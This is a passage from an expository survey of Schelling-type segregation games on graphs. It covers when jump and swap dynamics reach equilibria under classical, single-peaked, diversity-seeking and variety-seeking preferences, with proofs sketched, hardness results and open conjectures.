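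Let a group's weight be the product of (*n*ₜ − 1)! over the types present, divided by (*N* − 1)!, where *N* is the group's size and *n*ₜ is its number of type-*t* agents. When an agent who has a friend in her group moves to another group with friends, the product of all groups' weights is divided by her old share of friends among the others, (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and multiplied by her new share, *n*′/*N*′. Here *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of agents of her type in the old and new groups before the move, and *N* and *N*′ are the groups' sizes. The product therefore rises whenever her share does.

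For example, suppose a red agent moves from a group of two red and three blue agents to a group with one agent of each colour. Her share of friends rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the product rises from 1/12 to 1/6.

An agent with a utility of 0 needs separate treatment. She is the only one of her type in her group, and she moves only to a group where she has friends. If we count the types present in each group and add up these counts, her move lowers the total by one, while other profitable moves leave it unchanged. With *n* agents, there are therefore fewer than *n* moves like hers. Every other profitable move raises the product, so play must end.

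The classical jump game therefore always has an equilibrium on a graph made of separate cliques, no matter how many types there are or how few nodes are empty.

### Separate groups with other preferences

The division of agents into separate types is important for this result, because it ensures that a friend's friend is also a friend. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, types are numbers, and under the cutoff rule two agents are friends if their types differ by at most a fixed amount, so a friend's friend may be a stranger. With a cutoff of 4, an agent of type 5 is a friend of agents of types 1 and 9, who are strangers to each other. The paper gives an example with twelve agents in two groups, where a cycle of eight jumps returns everyone to where they started. Each jump lowers both the jumping agent's share of strangers among the others in her group and her average distance from them.

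The game nevertheless has an equilibrium. If agents dislike being alone, they can all stay in one group. If they like being alone, the paper uses a procedure that Milchtaich and Winter devised for average distances. With *k* groups, it puts the *k* − 1 agents with the lowest types in groups of their own and everyone else in the last group. The lowest member of a group then moves to the next group down whenever this lowers her cost. With *n* agents, this ends after at most *kn* moves, after which nobody wants to move in either direction.

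Swaps are easier because they do not change the size of a group. Everybody in a group divides by the same number before and after the swap, so a friendship is worth the same to both friends. The paper shows that total utility is then a potential function, even when the friendships form an arbitrary network.

Separate groups do not guarantee an equilibrium for every kind of preference. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018), in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, study agents who average the values they assign to the other members of their group. A stable arrangement always exists if no value is negative, but may not if some are. *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (2019) allows agents of two types to have any preferences over the mix of types in their group, and proves that deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete. Zeiler (2025), in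 *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games*, gives examples without an equilibrium in which all agents want the same mix but each can reach only some of the groups.

### Which ingredients cause the failure

The table compares jump games in which agents want friends or members of their own type, without stubborn agents or thresholds.

| What agents want | Neighbourhoods | Jumps always end | Equilibrium always exists |
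|---|---|---|---|
| Many friends, few strangers (linear) | Any graph | Yes | Yes |
| Large share of own type, self counted | Separate groups | Yes | Yes |
| Large share of own type, self not counted | Separate groups | Yes | Yes |
| Large share of friends in a social network, self not counted | Separate groups | No | Yes, if one group can hold everyone |
| Large share of own type, self counted | Any graph | No | Unknown |
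| Large share of own type, self not counted | Any graph | No | No |

For classical agents with types, an equilibrium can fail to exist only if neighbourhoods overlap. The third and last rows use the same utility and differ only in the graph. In a clique, all agents share the same mix of types. By contrast, after the jump from *c3*, the agents below it lose their only neighbour, while the agent on *b* loses just one of its four.

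Deligkas and colleagues make a similar point about games in which players choose computers to run their jobs. They write that potential functions work there because the computers are separate, whereas agents on a graph who care about how many neighbours they have may never settle.

Classical agents on paths and rings always reach an equilibrium, so overlap does not always prevent one. The entropy result does not show what happens on graphs that are close to separate cliques, such as a few cliques with an edge or two between them. Its calculation requires every member of a group to see the same mix of types, and even one connecting edge breaks this requirement for the agents at its ends.

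### What linear utility gives up

Linear utility restores equilibria by changing what agents want, and the new preferences are sometimes implausible. An agent who only counts her friends would leave two friends and no strangers for three friends and twenty strangers. Schelling's agents object to being in a small minority, but she does not. Giving strangers a negative weight fixes this example, but utility still depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If α = β = 1, four friends and two strangers are worth twice as much as two friends and one stranger, although the share of friends is 2/3 in both cases.

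Linear utility also cannot match the classical treatment of isolation, in which living alone is exactly as bad as living among only strangers, yet an extra stranger lowers the utility of an agent who has friends. Under linear utility, an extra stranger lowers utility only if β is positive, and then an agent would rather be alone than live among only strangers.

The utility does not have to be linear. Whether a move is profitable depends only on how an agent ranks her options, so each additional friend can be worth less than the one before. Deligkas and colleagues prove a similar result for agents who care only about how many neighbours they have. If all *n* agents want more neighbours, they stop jumping after at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 jumps, even if each values an extra neighbour differently.

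The potential function even works for a version of Schelling's threshold. An agent's share of friends is at least τ exactly when

(1 − τ)*f* − τ*e* ≥ 0.

Suppose the agent is content when this inequality holds and otherwise tries to bring the left side closer to 0. Every move she considers profitable then raises a linear utility with α = 1 − τ and β = τ, so Φ rises and play must end. Play ends at every threshold, including those above 2/3, where the two trees have no equilibrium if agents use shares.

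These agents accept the same neighbourhoods as the threshold agents of Chauhan and colleagues, except that isolated agents are now content. But they compare neighbourhoods below the threshold differently. At a threshold of one-half, a neighbourhood with one friend and three strangers has a share of 1/4, and one with three friends and seven strangers has a share of 3/10. An agent who uses shares would move from the first to the second. An agent who counts people would stay, because the first is two friends short of an even split and the second is four short.

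## Do agents who want mixed neighbourhoods reach an equilibrium?

Whether they do depends on what kind of mix they want. If agents want as many of their neighbours as possible to be of other types, every tree has an equilibrium, including the eleven-node tree. If they prefer a particular mix, such as half and half, an equilibrium may not exist even on a ring of five or six nodes, where classical agents always have one.

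### Where these preferences come from

Researchers introduced these preferences to make the agents more realistic, not to restore equilibria. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2022) starts from the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll. In 1982, 54% of black respondents preferred a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, and 14% preferred one that was all black. Later surveys asked all respondents about living where half of their neighbours were black. The share who favoured this or had no objection rose from 57% in 1988 to 82% in 2018.

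The later figures are weaker evidence of a preference for mixing. In 2018 only 33% were in favour, so about half of all respondents were indifferent, and indifference fits Schelling's tolerance threshold at least as well as it fits a preference for mixing.

*Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* cites the same survey and adds workplace examples, such as research groups that need people from several disciplines. The table compares the resulting utilities for two types. The single-peaked column assumes a utility function that peaks at one-half and is linear on both sides.

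| Neighbours | Classical | Single-peaked | Diversity-seeking | Variety-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One friend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One stranger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two friends, one stranger | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three strangers | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

### Swaps between agents with a favourite mix

In the single-peaked model, an agent counts herself among her friends, as she does under enemy aversion. Her share is

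*x* = (*f* + 1) / (*f* + *e* + 1),

and her utility is *p*(*x*). The function *p* rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at the peak Λ, then falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. Both sides have the same shape, stretched to fit: for *x* above Λ, *p*(*x*) equals *p*(Λ(1 − *x*)/(1 − Λ)). With a peak at 1/2, for example, shares of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally good. An agent with only friends around her has utility 0, which is harsher than the survey suggests.

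In swap games, whether agents are sure to reach an equilibrium depends on whether the peak exceeds 1/2. Bilò and colleagues proved that if the peak is at most 1/2 and the graph is almost regular, agents reach an equilibrium after at most *m* swaps, where *m* is the number of edges. The idea is simplest on a regular graph of degree *d*. If a red agent with *r* friends swaps with a blue agent who has *b* friends and is not its neighbour, the red agent will then have *d* − *b* friends and the blue agent *d* − *r*.

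- **Both have too few friends.** Each would have too many at the other's node, and would be no better off there than the other is now. They cannot both gain.
- **Red has too few and blue has too many.** Blue would still have too many, so she gains only if *d* − *r* is less than *b*. But then *d* − *b* is less than *r*, and red would have even fewer friends than before.
- **Both have too many.** Each can gain only by having fewer friends, so *r* + *b* must be greater than *d*.

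Only the last kind of swap can be profitable. The count used for classical swaps on regular graphs shows that each such swap lowers the number of matching pairs by 2(*r* + *b* − *d*), so the swaps must end.

If the peak is above 1/2, a ring of six nodes with three agents of each colour has no equilibrium. Apart from rotations and reflections, there are only three patterns:

- **RRRBBB.** The middle red agent and the middle blue agent have only friends around them and a utility of 0. They swap, which gives RBRBRB.
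- **RBRBRB.** Everyone has a share of 1/3. Two neighbours of different colours can both raise it to 2/3 by swapping, which they prefer when the peak is above 1/2. This gives RRBRBB.
- **RRBRBB.** The third and fourth agents also have shares of 1/3. They swap for 2/3 each, which gives RRRBBB again.

When the peak is exactly 1/2, shares of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally good, so the alternating pattern is stable. If agents broke such ties in favour of being in the majority, the game would again have no equilibrium, but the existence results still hold if they favour being in the minority.

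The paper's title slightly overstates these results. An equilibrium is guaranteed on every regular graph only if the peak is at most 1/2, but some games with a higher peak also have equilibria. On a complete graph, for instance, every placement is an equilibrium.

On trees, the guarantee covers a peak of exactly 1/2. Bilò and colleagues proved that if all agents of one colour occupy an independent set, meaning a set of nodes with no edges between them, the placement is a swap equilibrium for every peak from 1/(δ + 1) to 1/2, where δ is the smallest degree in the graph. Suppose the blue agents occupy such a set. A red agent who swapped with a non-adjacent blue agent would have only red neighbours and a utility of 0, so she would refuse. Swaps between neighbours also fail, because each blue agent is at or below the peak.

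The nodes of a bipartite graph form two independent sets, and the larger set always has room for the minority colour. Trees are bipartite, but a leaf has degree 1, so the only permitted peak is 1/2. On the ten-node tree, five blue agents can occupy five leaves, with red agents on the other leaf, the hubs and the root. Each blue agent then has one red neighbour and a share of 1/2, which is the peak, so no blue agent wants to swap.

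Bilò and colleagues show that swaps can cycle on general graphs even when the peak is 1/2, although their example has an equilibrium. They leave open whether every graph has an equilibrium when the peak is at most 1/2.

### Jumps between agents with a favourite mix

*Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* applies the same utility function to jump games. An isolated agent counts herself, so her same-type share is 1 and her utility is 0.

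Two red agents and one blue agent on a ring of five nodes have no equilibrium if the peak is at least 1/2. A red agent who is not next to the blue agent has a utility of 0 and can always improve by moving to an empty node beside the blue agent. In an equilibrium, both red agents would therefore be next to the blue agent. But then the blue agent has a share of 1/3, which she can raise to 1/2 by jumping to the far side of one of her neighbours. The red agent left behind then moves to the blue agent's other side, and the pattern repeats.

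This argument also works for some lower peaks, since it requires only that *p*(1/2) be greater than *p*(1/3). The rule for the shape of *p* makes this true for every peak above 2/5. For lower peaks, the paper gives improving cycles but no game without an equilibrium.

According to the paper's abstract, equilibria can also fail to exist on paths, but this example does not show that. On a path of five nodes, the same agents are stable if the blue agent is on the first node and the red agents are on the second and fourth. The isolated red agent would like to move next to the blue agent, but the blue agent's only neighbouring node is taken.

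Two conditions guarantee an equilibrium. In both, let blue be the less numerous colour.

If some independent set is large enough to hold all the blue agents and all the empty nodes, an equilibrium exists for every peak. Blue agents take the best nodes in the set, and red agents fill the rest of the graph, with the empty nodes also in the set. Every neighbour of an empty node is then red, so no red agent wants to move there. No blue agent wants to move either, because the blue agents already have the best nodes available to them.

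The eleven-node tree meets this condition. Red agents occupy *a*, *b* and the three hubs, and blue agents occupy five of the six leaves. Every blue agent has a share of 1/2 and would have the same share on the empty leaf. A red agent on that leaf would have only a red neighbour.

**Many leaves.** If the peak is at least 1/2 and the graph has at least as many leaves as blue agents, the blue agents can all occupy leaves, with red agents on the nodes next to them. Each blue agent again has a share of 1/2. No empty node is next to a blue agent, so a blue agent could not get a higher share by jumping, and a red agent would gain nothing.

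Even where equilibria exist, agents may never reach one by jumping. The paper gives cycles of improving jumps for every peak, including one on a regular graph with a single empty node and a peak of 1/2. On a ring with one empty node and a peak of 1/2, however, play ends after at most *n* jumps. If agents don't count themselves when computing their share of same-type neighbours, cycles can still occur and some regular graphs still have no equilibrium.

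### Are the equilibria mixed?

Agents who want mixed neighbourhoods do not necessarily get them. Bilò and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Junfu Zhang, who studied random swaps between such agents on a board, with some noise in their choices. The board was very likely to end up segregated.

Both single-peaked papers measure how mixed an equilibrium is by its degree of integration, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced. This is the number of agents with at least one neighbour of another type. In a single-peaked equilibrium, a red agent and a blue agent can't both lack such a neighbour, because in a swap game they would trade places, and in a jump game one of them would move next to the other colour. So every agent of at least one colour has a neighbour of the other colour.

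The two colours may still have very little contact in equilibrium. *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* describes a star with one extra node attached to one of its leaves. One blue agent and two or more red agents fill all but one of the nodes. If the blue agent is at the centre and the extra node is empty, every agent has a neighbour of the other colour. But with a peak of at least 1/2, the blue agent prefers one red neighbour to several, so she moves to the extra node. In the best equilibrium, only she and one red agent have a neighbour of the other colour.

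Finding a well-mixed equilibrium can also be hard even when finding some equilibrium is easy. On graphs where every node has three neighbours, swaps soon end if the peak is at most 1/2. Yet Bilò and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an equilibrium within a certain constant factor of the most integrated one. The proof uses dominating sets, which are sets of nodes such that every node outside the set has a neighbour in it. Every red agent has a blue neighbour exactly when the blue agents occupy a dominating set, and small dominating sets are hard to find, even approximately.

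### Can agents find an equilibrium by jumping?

*Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* also proves that, for every fixed rational peak, it is NP-hard to decide whether agents can reach an equilibrium from a given starting placement through profitable jumps. This is arguably a more practical question than whether an equilibrium exists, since agents would get there without anyone ordering them to make moves they dislike.

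The reduction starts from a logic problem in which each clause lists four conditions, and an assignment of true or false to *k* variables must satisfy at least two conditions in every clause. Each variable has two adjacent nodes, one for true and one for false. Each clause has a node adjacent to the nodes for its four conditions, and *k* side nodes adjacent to the clause node. Only *k* red agents move. A large clique of other agents does not move because its members are already close to their preferred mix.

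At a peak of 1/2, the movers have these shares, from best to worst:

| Where a mover lives | Her share |
|---|---|
| On a side node, with a mover on its clause node | 2/5 |
| On a clause node, with no other mover next to her | 11/16 |
| On a variable's node, with no other mover next to her | 12/17 |
| On a side node, with its clause node empty | 1/4 |

Suppose each variable has one mover, and the movers satisfy at least two conditions in every clause. A mover who jumped to a clause node would have at least one other mover next to her. Her share would then be 12/17 or further from 1/2, so she stays where she is. If some clause has fewer than two satisfied conditions, a mover can jump to its node and get a share of 11/16. The side nodes there then become attractive, and the other movers follow. The first mover now has so many friends around her that she leaves, and then the others no longer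 want to stay. The movers can therefore settle only if the logic problem has a solution.

The paper reports that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard if some agents are stubborn. It conjectures that the problem remains NP-hard without stubborn agents, at every peak, for both jumps and swaps. But Bilò and colleagues left open the possibility that every graph has an equilibrium for swaps with a peak of at most 1/2. If so, the answer is always yes in that case, and the problem cannot be NP-hard there unless P = NP.

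### Agents who want as many strangers as possible

In *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks*, an agent does not count herself, and her utility is the share of her neighbours who are strangers:

*u* = *e* / (*f* + *e*),

or 0 if she has no neighbours. For an agent with neighbours, this is one minus her classical utility. An isolated agent has 0 in both games, however, so one game is not simply the reverse of the other.

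Every tree has an equilibrium in this game, for any number of types and empty nodes, provided that no agent is stubborn. With one empty node, the construction is short:

1. Choose a leaf as the root and leave it empty. Its only neighbour is on level 1, that node's other neighbours are on level 2, and so on.
2. Line up the agents by type. Fill the odd levels first, from the deepest up to level 1.
3. Fill the even levels with the remaining agents, from level 2 downwards.

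We call the type of the agent on level 1 red. Only red agents can live on both odd and even levels, because the filling switches from odd to even levels right after level 1. Every edge joins an odd level to an even one, so agents of all other types have only neighbours of different types and a utility of 1. Some red agents may have a lower utility, but moving to the empty root would give them 0 because its only neighbour is red.

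On the eleven-node tree, let the root be a leaf of *c3*. Level 1 is *c3*, and level 2 consists of *b* and the other leaf of *c3*. Level 3 contains *a*, *c1* and *c2*, and level 4 contains their four leaves. Four red agents fill the odd levels, which contain *a* and the three hubs. The fifth red agent takes the other leaf of *c3*, and the blue agents take *b* and the four leaves on level 4.

All five blue agents have a utility of 1, as do the red agents on *a*, *c1* and *c2*. The red agent on *c3* has 1/2 and the one below her has 0, but neither can gain by moving to the empty leaf. Agents who want strangers as neighbours can alternate colours by level, so they do not need the tree to split into pieces that fit the number of agents of each colour.

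If there is more than one empty node, the proof removes leaves until the tree has one more node than there are agents, and fills that smaller tree as before. It then puts the removed nodes back and moves dissatisfied red agents, one by one, to empty nodes whose only neighbouring agent is of another type, where each gets a utility of 1. After a few preliminary rearrangements, these moves can be ordered so that they leave no agent worse off.

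Agents may not find such an equilibrium by themselves. The paper gives an improving cycle on a tree with one empty node, and if the agents who do not move in that cycle are stubborn, the game has no equilibrium. No one has yet shown whether the game on trees is weakly acyclic without stubborn agents.

Diversity-seeking agents always stop jumping eventually on paths, on rings, and on regular graphs with one empty node. In the last case, an agent has as many neighbours after her jump as before it, so a larger share of strangers means fewer friends, and the number of matching pairs falls. The same calculation with friends and strangers exchanged shows that classical jumps also end on regular graphs with one empty node. With four empty nodes, diversity-seeking agents can cycle on some regular graphs of degree 4.

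Jumps also eventually stop on spider graphs with one empty node. A spider is a tree in which only one node has more than two neighbours. In the classical game, jumps on a spider can cycle.

### Hardness with stubborn agents

Deciding whether a diversity-seeking game has an equilibrium is NP-complete if some agents are stubborn. The proof uses three free nodes, *x*, *y* and *z*, which can hold one red strategic agent at equilibrium but not two. Nodes *x* and *y* are adjacent, and stubborn agents occupy all other neighbours of the three nodes.

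| Node | Stubborn neighbours | Utility if the other agent is not next door | Utility if she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 blue | 1 | 1/2 |
| *y* | 1 red, 5 blue | 5/6 | 5/7 |
| *z* | 3 red, 4 blue | 4/7 | – |

A lone agent settles on *x*. If two agents occupy *x* and *y*, the one on *x* moves to *z* to get away from the other. The agent on *y* then moves to *x*, and the one on *z* moves to *y*, so *x* and *y are both occupied again. Agents here move to avoid a friend, whereas in the classical gadget they move to be near one.

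The rest of the graph contains a copy of a graph *H*, and there are *s* + 1 red strategic agents. If *H* has an independent set of *s* nodes, *s* agents can live there without being neighbours, and the last one lives on *x*. Each agent in the copy has a utility of (5*s* + 1)/(7*s* + 1), just above the 5/7 available at *y*. If *H* has no such set, two agents in the copy would have to be neighbours. Their utilities would be at most (5*s* + 1)/(7*s* + 2), just below 5/7, so one of them would join the agent on *x* and start the cycle.

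Nobody has found a diversity-seeking game with only strategic agents that lacks an equilibrium. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* reports that attempts to build one failed, and that the method Kreisel and colleagues used to replace stubborn agents does not carry over directly.

### Agents who count the types around them

A diversity-seeking agent is fully satisfied if all her neighbours are of one type other than her own. In *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a neighbourhood is truly diverse. In their model, an agent's utility is the number of types other than her own among her neighbours. A red agent with five blue neighbours has a utility of 1, and one with a blue and a green neighbour has a utility of 2. Agarwal and colleagues had suggested counting types this way in 2019, but as a measure of a placement's diversity,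 not as something agents want.

With two types, an agent's utility is 1 if she has at least one neighbour of the other type and 0 otherwise. Total utility is the degree of integration, and it is also a potential function. An agent who jumps had a utility of 0, so she had no neighbours of the other type, and her leaving lowers nobody's utility. Her arrival cannot lower her new neighbours' utility either. Each jump therefore raises the total by at least 1, and play ends after at most *n* jumps.

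In the reference placement on the eleven-node tree, only the agents on *b*, *c2* and *c3* have a stranger next to them. A red agent on a leaf of *c1* can jump to the empty leaf below *c2*, which raises the total utility from 3 to 4. A blue agent on a leaf of *c3* can then jump to the leaf the red agent left. This gives both the blue agent and the red agent on *c1* a stranger, so the total rises to 6. Four more jumps can bring it to 10, where every agent has a utility of 1.

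Unlike in the single-peaked game, a most integrated placement is always an equilibrium in the two-type game. On the star with an extra node, the blue agent at the centre has no reason to leave, because having many red neighbours is as good as having one.

With three types, jumps can cycle. Narayanan and colleagues give an example on a graph where every node has three neighbours and three nodes are empty. A red, a blue and a green agent take turns to jump, each moving from a node where her neighbours include one other type to a node where they include two. Each jump leaves the next agent with only one other type around her, and after six jumps all three agents are back where they started.

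If only one node is empty, play always ends, whatever the graph and the number of types. Suppose an agent has *t* types other than her own around her node and jumps to the empty node, which has at least *t* + 1. Her old node is now empty and has at most *t* + 1 types around it, the *t* other types and perhaps her own. The number of types around the empty node therefore never rises. If it stays the same, she has left a neighbour of her own type and has none at her new node, so the number of adjacent pairs of agents of the same type falls. A sequence of such jumps therefore cannot return to its start.

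Play also ends on paths and rings, and on graphs with two empty nodes where every node has degree 3. On trees, an equilibrium always exists, by nearly the same construction as for diversity-seeking agents. Equilibria also exist on ordinary grids with both pairs of opposite edges joined, and on rings two nodes wide. The example in which moves repeat in a cycle is on a ring two nodes wide, so no potential function could have proved existence there. For swaps, Narayanan and colleagues report a 2025 result by Li, Narayanan and Opatrny that variety-seeking agents always stop swapping eventually, on every graph.

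It is not known whether every variety-seeking jump game has an equilibrium. Narayanan and colleagues conjecture that every such game has one, and that jumps always end in games with two empty nodes. In their experiments on random graphs, they found cycles only with three or more empty nodes, which supports the second conjecture but gives little evidence for or against the first.
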